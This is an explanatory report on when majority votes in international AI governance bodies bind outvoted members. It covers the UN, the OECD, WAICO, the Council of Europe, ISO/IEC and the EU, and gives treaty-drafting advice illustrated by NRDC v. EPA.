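# Majority-binding decisions on shared funding, testing and standards in multi-party AI governance bodies

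## What it means for a majority to bind an outvoted member

Governments or companies can jointly set up a body to fund AI research, test AI models or write safety standards. Its founding agreement is the treaty, statute or contract that creates it and sets its powers and voting rules. If that agreement lets a majority decide, some members will eventually lose a vote on something that requires them to pay money or limits what they can do. Whether they must comply depends mostly on what they signed, and partly on whether anyone can enforce it.

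Suppose five governments jointly run a laboratory to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each pays a fifth of its $50 million annual budget. Three members vote to raise the budget to $80 million and two vote against. The increase would raise each member's share from $10 million to $16 million. What obliges the two outvoted members to pay the extra $6 million each?

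Whether a majority vote binds outvoted members depends on the founding agreement. If the agreement provides only that the members shall meet every year to discuss the budget, the two members that voted no owe nothing new. If it provides that a majority approves the budget and that every member shall pay the share the majority fixes, each of the two legally owes $16 million even though it voted no.

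### The voting rule and the legal force of the result

A voting rule sets how many members must agree before a body can adopt a decision. Members have a legal duty to carry out a binding decision but are free not to follow a recommendation. A body can adopt either kind by majority or unanimously, so the voting rule alone does not determine whether a decision is binding.

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, but its decisions mostly do not bind its members. Under Article 18 of the United Nations Charter, each member has one vote, important questions need two thirds of the members present and voting, and other questions need a simple majority. On most subjects, Articles 10 to 14 give the Assembly power only to discuss, study and recommend. In November 2026, one of its committees passed a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions (CNews, *Россия добилась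 принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, 2026). The 79 were fewer than half of the 178 states that took a position, but the draft passed because abstentions do not count as votes. The full Assembly takes up the text in December. Even if it adopts the resolution, neither the 57 opponents nor the 79 supporters will have a duty to carry it out.

The UN General Assembly can bind outvoted members on the organisation's expenses. Article 17 of the Charter provides that the members shall bear these expenses "as apportioned by the General Assembly". Some states once argued that because the Assembly can only recommend peacekeeping operations, it cannot make anyone pay for them. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in its advisory opinion *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962). The Court found that some of the Assembly's decisions under Article 18 are recommendations,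 but that others, including budgetary decisions, have "dispositive force and effect", meaning that they settle the matter themselves. An apportionment adopted by a two-thirds vote therefore obliges every member to pay its part, even though a recommendation adopted by the same majority is not binding.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) normally decides by "mutual agreement of all the Members" rather than by majority, under its founding treaty, the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960). Its decisions bind all members unless the treaty provides otherwise. Recommendations need the same unanimity but are not binding. A member that abstains does not block a decision, but the decision does not apply to it. No decision binds a member until that member has completed its own constitutional procedures.

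| | Members must carry it out | Members remain free |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority decides** | UN General Assembly's apportionment of expenses | Most UN General Assembly resolutions |
| **All must agree** | OECD decisions | OECD recommendations |

*From Scoring to Aggregation* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) makes the same separation in its measure of how much authority states share in 76 international organisations. A body scores 0.33 if it needs unanimity or consensus, 0.66 if it decides by qualified majority (any required majority larger than half), and 1 if it decides by simple majority. The measure then multiplies this score by a weight for how firmly decisions bind and whether members must first ratify them domestically. In the paper's worked example, decisions bind only conditionally (0.75) and only those members that ratify them (0.5), which gives a multiplier of 0.375.

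A simple majority on those terms scores 0.375, barely more than the 0.33 for a body that needs unanimity but whose decisions bind outright. The weights are conventions, so the second decimal means little. Still, the comparison suggests that a drafter who concedes ratification can offset much of the gain from winning majority voting.

The count itself can also run in several ways, and for the laboratory's budget they give different answers:

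- Under consensus, a decision passes when no member formally objects, and nobody counts votes. Either opponent could stop the increase by speaking up.
- Under a two-thirds rule the increase needs four votes of five. Any two members then form a blocking minority, the smallest group whose opposition stops a decision.
- In a weighted vote, members hold different numbers of votes, usually by contribution, size or use. Suppose the two opponents pay 30 and 25 per cent of the budget, the other three pay 15 per cent each, and votes follow payments. The increase fails by 45 to 55.
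- A double majority requires a decision to win two separate counts, here of members and of money. The increase would win among members and fail on money.

A higher voting threshold makes decisions slower to reach but each member less likely to be outvoted. The legal scholars Posner and Sykes describe this trade-off, according to Forethought's rough research note *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026).

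### Consent given in advance

*Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (Helfer, 2007) describes consent as the premise of international law for centuries. It cites Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside the treaty without that state's consent. The article would protect a sixth government that never joined the laboratory, but not the two that joined and then lost a vote.

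Those two consented once, when they accepted a procedure for making later decisions. Meyer (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance*, contrasts this with the older idea of a treaty as a contract, in which each party is bound only by obligations it has individually accepted. Under collective decision-making, the states' votes merge into a single decision of the institution. Meyer found that decisions formally binding on dissenters remained relatively rare. His examples are the UN Security Council, when it acts under its enforcement powers, and technical adjustments to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Helfer adds the International Monetary Fund, where certain amendments bind every member once three fifths of the members, holding 85 per cent of the votes, approve them.

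Lawyers disagree about whether this kind of consent is real consent. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway sets out, without necessarily endorsing it, an argument Helfer takes up that a state joining such a body must realise that its obligations will change over time, and knowingly accepts the process. The international lawyer Christian Tomuschat, however, called anticipatory consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction", because a state that accepts a procedure has not accepted the substance of everything the procedure may later produce. Helfer leans towards Tomuschat's view. He points out that nobody can coerce a state as a court can coerce a citizen, so a state may still refuse a new duty after joining, and is more likely to do so the more burdensome the duty is.

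Both camps accept that the duty exists. They disagree about how much a government that dislikes a new obligation will care that it signed the founding agreement long ago, and Helfer's caution on this seems right. The laboratory's members agreed to let a majority set budgets, but not to the specific figure of $80 million. If the founding agreement had capped annual increases at, say, 20 per cent, what the members consented to would have been much closer to what the majority decided.

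Companies also routinely agree in advance to be bound by later decisions. FINRA, which regulates securities brokers in the United States, is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a private body that makes and enforces rules for its industry, usually under a government supervisor. Its by-law *Application for Membership* requires applicants to agree to pay dues and to comply with FINRA's rules and all rulings, orders and decisions under them. A firm agrees to this before it knows what the later decisions will be. Shareholders are in a similar position. In a Delaware ruling quoted by JD Supra, a legal news site, the court reasoned that investors who bought stock knew that the board could adopt by-laws unilaterally and that those by-laws would bind them.

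A statute, unlike a contract, can bind a company that never agreed to it. The larger difference between companies and states is in enforcement. A company that breaks its membership contract can expect the other side to sue in a national court, whereas often no court has power over a government unless that government has accepted the court's jurisdiction.

### Why money, testing and standards differ

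An outvoted member can break a duty to pay by doing nothing, but everyone can see the breach because the sum and the date are definite. The duty is usually an assessed contribution, which each member owes under a fixed scale, rather than a voluntary gift. The UN's Committee on Contributions advises the General Assembly on how to divide expenses broadly according to capacity to pay. If the two members that opposed the laboratory each withhold the disputed $6 million, the laboratory is $12 million short. The shortfall does harm, but the other three members can cover it or trim the programme.

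The other members cannot cover for a member that refuses a test. Suppose the majority decides that every member's frontier models must undergo a new test of their ability to help with cyberattacks. The laboratory then needs access to the models, and probably to engineers and documents. A private company in the outvoted member's territory may hold all of these, and no other member can supply them. Delay may be as effective as refusal, because a developer can release or replace a model before the examiners get access.

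A common standard raises another difficulty because it usually has no effect until domestic rules change. A government may accept that it lost the vote and send a bill to parliament, but the bill may fail. One answer is the OECD's deference to constitutional procedures, though it lets each member's institutions decide when a decision starts to bind. Another is tacit acceptance, under which a rule change binds every member that does not object by a deadline. A founding agreement may also grant an opt-out, which lets a member exempt itself from a decision that binds the others. Abstention at the OECD is close to an opt-out that a member must use during the vote.

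### Comply, refuse or leave

An outvoted member can comply, refuse or leave. If it complies, it may also put a formal protest on the record. Refusal need not be open. One of the laboratory's opponents, for example, might keep paying the old $10 million, pay the rest a year late, or raise one procedural question after another. A member that uses an opt-out is doing none of these things, because the decision never bound it.

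Founding agreements can set consequences for members that refuse to comply and conditions for leaving. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly if its arrears reach the amount it owed for the preceding two full years, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. An OECD member may leave on twelve months' notice. If the laboratory adopted a notice period of that length, its founding agreement should specify whether a departing member owes $10 million or $16 million for its final year.

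The law determines what an outvoted member owes, but whether the member complies will depend on whether it would lose more by refusing or leaving. A threat to leave can also deter a vote. If a member of a five-member body pays 30 per cent of the budget and says it may leave, the other four have reason to reconsider calling the vote.

### Why members want majority decisions, and why they fear them

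The case for majority decisions rests largely on the power that consensus gives a single objector. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified, met in Geneva to discuss AI-controlled weapons. They decide by consensus, so any country can block an agreement, as WFTV reported in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Around 100 nations supported moving towards regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, Løvold (2026) wrote in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, and the conference settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

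A majority vote would have opened negotiations that week, but it would not have bound Russia or the United States to the resulting treaty, since each could have declined to ratify it. Under consensus, however, a holdout can influence even agreements it never intends to join. Meyer gives the example of the 2010 conference that added the crime of aggression to the statute of the International Criminal Court, where states that wanted weaker amendments won concessions even though some of them probably did not intend to ratify the result.

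Members fear that a majority will use the body against the minority's interests, and they fear it most where they have most to lose. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed, as WTOP News reported in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Although the panel's job is to assess evidence, the American delegate objected that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and said that her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. A vote on access to American models would draw a stronger objection than this vote on a panel of experts did.

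Governments may rely on consensus in one forum and majority voting in another. In a single month, Russia used the consensus rule in Geneva to keep a word out of a report and a majority vote in New York to pass its own AI resolution over 57 objections.

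## Checking what existing AI bodies can decide by vote

Governments have set up several international bodies that deal with AI, and in 2026 they discussed stronger ones. To find out whether a majority in such a body could bind an outvoted member, a reader can put four questions to its founding text:

- Who votes? In a treaty body only members vote, and a state that has signed the treaty without ratifying it is normally not yet a member.
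- What majority does a decision need? This depends on the quorum (the number of members that must attend), on whether abstentions count, and on what happens when members seek consensus and fail to reach it.
- Is the result binding? The clauses on the body's powers usually settle this, rather than the clause on voting.
- What happens to a member that ignores the result? It may lose its vote or face a court, or nothing may happen.

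In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored fifteen AI bodies and instruments from 0 to 5, giving one point each for a published charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a settled membership. The OECD's AI Principles, a recommendation that no government has to follow, score 4, the same as the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is a treaty. The score measures how far a body is set up to take decisions, but governments may still be free to disregard those decisions.

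### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment*, 2026). Brazil, Serbia and Cuba were also among the first signatories (Reuters, *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*). Others, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), and by November China counted 38 founding members.

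Russia's foreign ministry has published the text, according to Klerk.ru, a Russian business news site. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through its main articles (2026).

The member states decide in a Council. Under Article 7, at least two thirds of all members must attend, and they decide by consensus. If consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", two thirds of the members present and voting can adopt the decision.

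If all 38 signatories ratified, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of those 26, fewer than half of the membership, could pass a decision. Magliveras makes a similar point about the original 29. He puts the smallest winning vote at 13, but the quorum would be 20, and two thirds of 20, rounded up, is 14. Fewer votes could be enough if some of those present abstain and the Council follows the UN practice of not counting them as voting. At a full meeting of 38, a decision would need 26 votes, so 13 opponents could block it by voting no. They could also block it by staying away and denying the meeting its quorum.

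The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. With three members the quorum is two, and Magliveras warns that a single member could then carry a decision. This would happen only if the other member present abstained, because if both voted, both would have to agree.

Article 7 also raises the question of who declares that every effort has been exhausted, because a member that expects to lose can always ask for another round of talks. Magliveras expects the Council's rules of procedure to define its chairperson's powers, so a government considering joining should read those rules as closely as the agreement.

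Whether the results bind members is less clear, and the answer probably differs between rules and money. The functions in Article 3 include aligning and coordinating governance rules and technical standards, and building policy consensus, which describes cooperation more than command. Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO could one day issue legally binding principles without a new treaty, but he identifies no article that obliges an outvoted member to apply them. Drafters who wanted that obligation would have to add it to the text.

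The agreement is firmer on money. Under Article 9, the Council sets members' annual contributions using a scale based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. The scale may also reflect a member's level of development and capacity to pay. The Postal Union's constitution lets each country choose its class. If WAICO copies that feature, a majority could raise the total budget but not move an unwilling member into a higher class. WAICO may also accept money from companies, individuals and outside governments if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. Such income would reduce the leverage of any member that threatens to stop paying.

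Article 17 requires a member to give at least a year's notice before leaving, and leaving does not cancel its existing obligations, which Magliveras says include unpaid contributions. A member that gave notice the day after losing a budget vote would therefore probably owe at least another year's contributions at the new rate. He describes no penalty, such as losing its vote, for a member that stays and does not pay.

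It is unclear whether the agreement is in force yet. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026, and three days later the foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify and described the organisation as still being set up, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. Russia's government then accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it. The agreement needs three ratifications, and China and Russia provide two, so the date may apply only to the decree.

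### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in resolution 79/325 (2025). It appointed the panel's members by a vote of 117 to 2, which took effect at once. The two opponents could not keep anyone off the panel, so on this narrow matter the majority decided for everyone.

The panel itself has no such power. Its members serve as individual experts and summarise research in reports that inform policy without prescribing it, so a government can reject a finding without breaching any obligation. The panel's preliminary report (July 2026) assesses evidence on AI's capabilities, risks and effects.

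The Global Dialogue first met in July 2026. Governments, companies and other groups exchange views there, and the co-chairs summarise the discussion, so nobody can be outvoted. Magliveras concludes that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding law on AI.

Funding is again the exception. If the Assembly puts any of the panel's or the dialogue's costs into the UN's regular budget, the United States owes its assessed share of them, even though it voted against the panel.

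### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) is a binding treaty, but its oversight body, the Conference of the Parties, cannot issue binding rules. Every state that has ratified the convention takes part in the Conference. Under Article 23, the Conference may recommend how to interpret and apply the convention, and it adopts its own rules of procedure by consensus.

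Amending the convention is harder still, because the Committee of Ministers, in which the Council of Europe's governments take decisions, must approve the amendment and every party must then accept it under Article 28. A majority therefore cannot add to the duties a party accepted by ratifying, and one party can block an amendment for all the others by never replying. The financial contribution of a party from outside the Council of Europe also requires that party's agreement.

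The Conference may have no members for some time. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and in August 2026 Magliveras counted none.

### The testing network and the OECD partnership

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the existing body most like the five-government testing laboratory. Its members are public institutes that evaluate AI models. Governments launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025. The institutes compare methods and run joint tests, but any of them can decline to use a test the others have designed. The network's founding mission statement describes a forum for technical cooperation and does not give a majority the power to order access to a model.

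The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 as a separate initiative and merged its work with the OECD's in 2024. Guey and colleagues classify both the partnership and the testing network as bodies that admit members on the basis of shared values. Shared values may make agreement easier to reach, but they do not change what a decision obliges members to do. The partnership produces research and policy advice and builds on the OECD's AI Principles, which remain a recommendation.

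The OECD could in theory go further and adopt a binding decision on AI, but under its unanimity rule no member could be outvoted.

### Votes on technical standards

Members are routinely outvoted in the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two international organisations that publish technical standards. Each country votes through a single national standards body, and some of these bodies are private associations rather than government agencies.

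To pass, a final draft needs at least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members to be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast to be against. Abstentions do not count. If only participating members vote, the effective threshold is therefore three quarters. With 30 such votes, 21 in favour would meet the two-thirds requirement, but the draft would still fail because the nine against make up 30 per cent of the total. It would need 23 in favour.

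ISO and IEC also use the word "consensus" more loosely than most treaty bodies do. They define it as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned, and state that it need not mean unanimity. A single objector therefore cannot use the consensus requirement to claim a veto.

The committee can settle the text of an international standard over the objections of a large minority, but an outvoted national body does not have to adopt the standard, and companies in its country do not have to follow it. The standard becomes compulsory only when a law or a contract requires it. The EU attaches further consequences to its own standards and common specifications.

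### The 2026 calls for something stronger

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories made promises about their own conduct, which is different from agreeing to let a majority decide later what "appropriate" means.

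Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Governments have yet to draft the framework, so the four questions cannot yet be answered for it. Including independent oversight would not by itself settle them, because an overseer can report that a member has broken a rule even if the rule applies only to members that accepted it.

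### Whether only the EU can bind an outvoted government

An EU government can be bound by a vote on AI that it lost, but not in the AI Board. The EU's AI Act created the Board, which has one representative from each member state. Under Article 65 of the Act, the representatives adopt the Board's rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority. Under Article 66, however, the Board's role is to advise the European Commission and the member states, and to issue recommendations and opinions.

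The binding votes take place elsewhere, in the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states adopt laws such as the AI Act jointly with the European Parliament. The Council normally needs votes from at least 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, including those whose ministers voted against it.

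The AI Act also lets the Commission adopt detailed measures, called implementing acts, after a committee of member-state representatives has voted on the draft by the same double majority. These measures can bind outvoted governments too. If a government does not comply, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose a financial penalty if the government ignores its judgment.

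Among the bodies compared here, the hypothesis that only EU bodies can currently bind an outvoted government on AI therefore holds for rules on how governments and companies must act, but not for money. The UN General Assembly can already charge an outvoted member for AI work in the regular budget, and WAICO's Council appears able to do something similar once the agreement is in force. The UN Security Council is another exception in principle, since its enforcement powers are not limited by subject, but any of its five permanent members could veto a measure on AI.

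For a drafter, the EU differs from the other bodies more in how it enforces decisions than in the size of the majority it requires. WAICO's two-thirds rule is sometimes easier to meet than the EU's double majority, but a government that ignores an EU rule can be taken to a court whose jurisdiction it accepted when it joined.

| Body | Who votes | Majority | Binding? | If a member ignores the result |
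|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO Council | Member states | Consensus, then two thirds of those present and voting | Probably on contributions; unclear on rules | No penalty that Magliveras describes |
| UN General Assembly, on the AI panel | UN members | Simple or two-thirds majority | On appointments and budget; not on the panel's findings | Possible loss of vote for large arrears |
| UN Global Dialogue | Nobody | None | No | Nothing |
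| Council of Europe Conference of the Parties | States that have ratified | Consensus on rules of procedure; all parties for amendments | Recommendations are not | Nothing |
| Testing network | Nobody, on binding rules | Agreement among institutes | No | Nothing |
| OECD, including its AI partnership | OECD members, on legal instruments | All that do not abstain | Decisions are; the AI Principles are not | Nothing, for the Principles |
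| ISO/IEC AI committee | National standards bodies | Two thirds in favour and at most a quarter against | No | Nothing |
| EU AI Board | Member states | Two thirds for its rules of procedure | No | Nothing |
| Council of the EU and implementing committees | Member states | 55 per cent of states with 65 per cent of population | Yes, once the law or measure is adopted | Court action and possible financial penalties |

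## Writing the power to bind into the founding agreement

The World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement lets a two-thirds majority of its Council adopt rules without clearly obliging outvoted members to apply them. A drafter who wants the majority to bind needs five things in the text:

- a list of the subjects on which a majority may decide
- a sentence that makes those decisions binding
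- a line between the treaty's core, which changes only by ratification, and technical annexes, which change by vote
- limits on the power
- a court or panel to rule when a member says the body has exceeded it.

Much of this is still unsettled for AI. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering 49 proposals for new bodies, leaves open whether these bodies should decide by consensus or simple majority, and what rules should govern changes to their mandates.

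### The subjects and the binding sentence

For the laboratory that five governments run to test frontier models, the first two clauses might read:

> The Council may decide by majority on (a) the annual budget, (b) the tests that frontier models must undergo and (c) the thresholds in Annex 1. Such a decision binds every member, including those that voted against it or were absent, from the date set in the decision. On all other subjects, the Council may only make recommendations.

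International organisations can have implied powers. In 1949 the International Court of Justice advised that the UN held powers that its Charter did not mention but that were essential to its duties. If the founding agreement has a closed list of the decisions a majority can make binding, it is harder for a majority to claim an unwritten power to bind.

The subjects also need narrow wording. Under the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and the Council may act against threats to "international peace and security". Guzman (2011), in *Against Consent*, thinks it would strain credibility for the Council to use that phrase to regulate international banking. The Council has nevertheless read the phrase broadly. Weeks after the attacks of September 2001, it ordered UN members to criminalise the financing of terrorism. Helfer recounts that it took the core of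 that order from a convention only four states had ratified and imposed it on all 191 members. A clause that let a majority of the laboratory's members decide on "AI safety" would invite similarly broad readings.

### What belongs in the core and what in an annex

Under ordinary treaty law, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. If every change to the laboratory's agreement needed five ratifications, one slow parliament could delay a new test for years. But a majority with the power to change everything could oblige a government that had joined to share research to open its companies' models to inspectors.

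Dividing the agreement into a core and an annex avoids both problems. The core contains the duty to have frontier models tested before release. The annex sets the capability threshold that defines a frontier model, for example a score on a test of cyberattack skills. When the test becomes too easy for new models, the majority can replace it without asking any parliament to reconsider the duty.

| Provision | Where it goes | How it changes |
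|---|---|---|
| Duty to have frontier models tested | Core | Ratification |
| List of subjects for majority decision | Core | Ratification |
| Ceiling on each member's yearly payment | Core | Ratification |
| Capability threshold | Annex | Majority, within a range fixed in the core |
| Test methods | Annex | Majority |
| Annual budget | Yearly decision | Majority, up to the ceiling |

The fourth row gives a range because a change in a number can amount to a new duty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that sets its thresholds by the amount of computation used in training, because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires inspectors' approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.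 A technical body can change both thresholds. They estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000, could complete a run of 10^22 operations in about a week and a run of 10^24 in about two years.

Suppose the laboratory's annex also set its threshold by computation, and the majority lowered it from 10^24 to 10^22. A duty that had applied to large developers would then apply to any firm that could run half a million dollars' worth of chips for a week. The core could prevent this by fixing a minimum threshold or limiting how much the threshold may change in a year.

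A vote that binds every party, even if only on an annex, would still be unusual. Helfer found that when treaties let a majority adopt amendments, they typically also require ratification. When changes take effect without ratification, the parties usually either adopt them by consensus or can object individually. Guzman describes several tiers of amendments at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Some need every member's approval, some bind only the members that accept them, and some can bind all members once two thirds approve. In practice, WTO members decide by consensus.

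### Limits, and a judge of the limits

Numerical limits are the easiest to apply. A panel can tell at once whether a budget exceeds $60 million, but could argue for months over whether it is "reasonable". Other useful limits would bar the Council from demanding copies of a model, or from imposing a test on one member's companies that it does not impose on every member's.

Limits on a body's power protect only the members that can invoke them. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the head of the technical body change thresholds at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless an Executive Council approves it. Every council member has a veto, but the only initial members are the United States and China, so all other parties would have to follow thresholds on which they had no vote. The draft also lets the technical body's work modify the scope of "dangerous AI activities",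 a term on which much of the treaty depends. That wording would make it hard to tell when the body had exceeded its powers.

If the agreement names no judge, each member will decide for itself whether a decision was lawful, and an outvoted member has an obvious reason to decide that it was not. An outside ruling can lead the body to correct an unlawful decision. In 1959 the assembly of the UN's maritime organisation elected a safety committee. The founding convention reserved at least eight seats for the largest ship-owning nations, but the majority passed over Liberia and Panama, whose large fleets were mostly foreign-owned. The International Court of Justice advised in 1960, by nine votes to five, that the assembly had not followed the convention. The assembly then dissolved the committee and elected a new one.

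A new AI body outside the UN could not use this route, because only UN organs and authorised UN agencies can ask the Court for an advisory opinion. Its members could not sue it there either, since only states can be parties to contentious cases. The Court also starts with a presumption in the organisation's favour, as it did in *Certain Expenses*. The body therefore needs its own arbitration panel, with a deadline for rulings and a clause in its founding agreement making them final.

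The agreement should also specify what a member must do while the panel deliberates. It can require the member to pay a disputed contribution before the panel rules, because the body can refund the money. If the dispute is over access to a model, the panel should rule within weeks and before the inspection, because inspectors cannot unlearn what they see. The developer should hold back the model's release until the panel rules.

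### NRDC v. EPA: a decision that a national court would not enforce

Even a well-drafted decision may have no force in a member's own courts. The best-known American case concerns methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer.

In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed that developed countries would stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by 2005. They made this change through an "adjustment", which needs no ratification. The new text allowed exemptions for whatever amounts the parties might later "decide to permit" for critical uses. At the same meeting the parties adopted guidelines under which a government should allow new production for these uses only after taking all feasible steps to reduce the need for it, and only if existing stocks were not sufficient.

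The United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 metric tons for 2005. The parties deadlocked in November 2003 and agreed at an extraordinary meeting the following March. They accepted American critical uses of 8,942 tons, of which 7,659 could come from new production and consumption and 1,283 from stocks. They added that each government "should ensure" that it applied the earlier guidelines and took stocks into account.

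The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then authorised the full 7,659 tons, without reducing the figure to reflect the country's total stocks, which appear to have been at least as large as the year's allocation. It also let non-critical users draw on those stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the Clean Air Act allowed exemptions only so far as they were consistent with the Protocol, and that the agency had therefore broken American law by ignoring the parties' conditions.

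The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit first dismissed *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* because it thought the risk to the group's members was trivial. On rehearing, it accepted that the rule would probably give skin cancer to two to four of the group's nearly half a million members, and it considered the legal argument. Writing for the court, Randolph (2006) ruled against the group, holding that the parties' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them.

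His first reason was that treating the decisions as law would raise a constitutional question, because Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's approval. Randolph avoided ruling on whether Congress could do that by reading the Protocol as an "ongoing international political commitment". He argued by analogy that if the United States ratified a treaty to save fuel, and the parties later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think American law had changed.

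His second reason was that nothing in the Protocol's text suggested that later decisions would bind domestic courts. The exemption clause was an "agreement to agree", and the decisions filled gaps in it rather than interpreting its words. The other parties' conduct supported this reading, since they had not used the Protocol's non-compliance procedure against the United States.

Meyer describes conferences of treaty parties as essentially "international legislatures". The D.C. Circuit refused to treat this one as a legislature, even though the United States had joined the consensus. A government that had voted against a decision would have at least as good a case against being bound by it. The court did not rule on the ceiling of 7,659 tons, because the agency had kept to it, and other governments could still press the United States to honour the conditions. The same court rejected a challenge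 to the 2007 methyl bromide rule in January 2008, according to Wiley Rein (2008), the law firm that represented the industry's side.

Better drafting might have changed the result. Congress had defined the Protocol to include amendments in force and "adjustments", but not decisions. Both sides accepted that the conditions on stocks were not adjustments. If the parties had put those conditions into the 1997 adjustment, the group could have argued that they were part of the Protocol and so of the Clean Air Act. A later adjustment would have been less certain to work, because Congress had barred the agency from imposing a phase-out stricter than the Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998.

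Legislation would have been safer. Congress could have written the conditions on stocks into the statute, or required the agency to turn each decision of the parties into a domestic rule within limits Congress had set. But merely adding the word "decisions" to the statute's definition would have forced the court to face the constitutional question it had avoided.

Naming an international court in the treaty does not solve this problem either. In a concurring opinion, Judge Harry Edwards left open whether American courts must follow the judgments of an international tribunal that the United States has agreed to obey. The Supreme Court largely settled the question in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), holding that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not automatically enforceable in American courts.

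Each member of the laboratory should pass implementing legislation before its ratification counts. The legislation should let a national agency order developers to take any test the Council adopts under the annex. Otherwise, an American developer that refused a test might not be breaking any American law, even if the US government had voted for the test.

### Parliaments and constitutions

Parliaments control spending in most democracies. Under the US Constitution, for example, no money leaves the Treasury without an appropriation by Congress. A vote by the laboratory's Council can therefore create a debt between governments but cannot release the money to pay it. A ceiling in the core helps because parliaments approve it when they ratify the agreement, and the annual vote then decides only how much of the approved sum the body will call on.

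Germany's Federal Constitutional Court required such a ceiling in 2012 for the European Stability Mechanism, the eurozone's rescue fund, whose treaty could oblige members to pay in more capital. The court allowed Germany to ratify the treaty only if the country's liability could not rise above about €190 billion without its representative's agreement, and if secrecy rules did not keep the German parliament uninformed. The eurozone governments issued a joint declaration confirming both points, and Germany ratified.

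The same court also reserves the right to decide whether an international body has exceeded its powers. In 2020 it ruled that the European Central Bank had done so with a bond-buying programme, although the EU's own Court of Justice had upheld the programme. Germany stayed in the programme, but the conflict showed that a national court might reject a ruling by the court that the treaty names. Governments should therefore ask their lawyers about such limits before they sign, while they can still change the text.

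### Whether binding without fresh consent is a good idea

Guzman argues against requiring consent for every new rule. If each state can refuse, only changes that benefit every affected state will pass, so reforms that would greatly help most states are blocked along with harmful ones. He also doubts that consent secures compliance. Many developing countries accepted the WTO's intellectual property rules because joining required it, and they have often failed to comply. A rule that states often break can also still do good, as the ban on war crimes does if it prevents some of them.

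Helfer agrees with much of this diagnosis but worries more that unwilling states will disobey. Binding everyone removes what he calls the participation deficit, because no state can stay outside the rule, but it may worsen the compliance deficit. He argues that when all members gain from a new rule, the power to bind merely saves time. It does more when a rule burdens some members more than others, which is also when states are most likely to disobey.

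Others treat consent as the source of a rule's legitimacy. The international lawyer Louis Henkin, whom Helfer quotes, wrote that for treaties "consent is essential". The most persuasive argument for this view is that ratification lets elected representatives examine a duty before it binds their country, whereas a vote in an international council may not. The American and German judges defended much the same principle.

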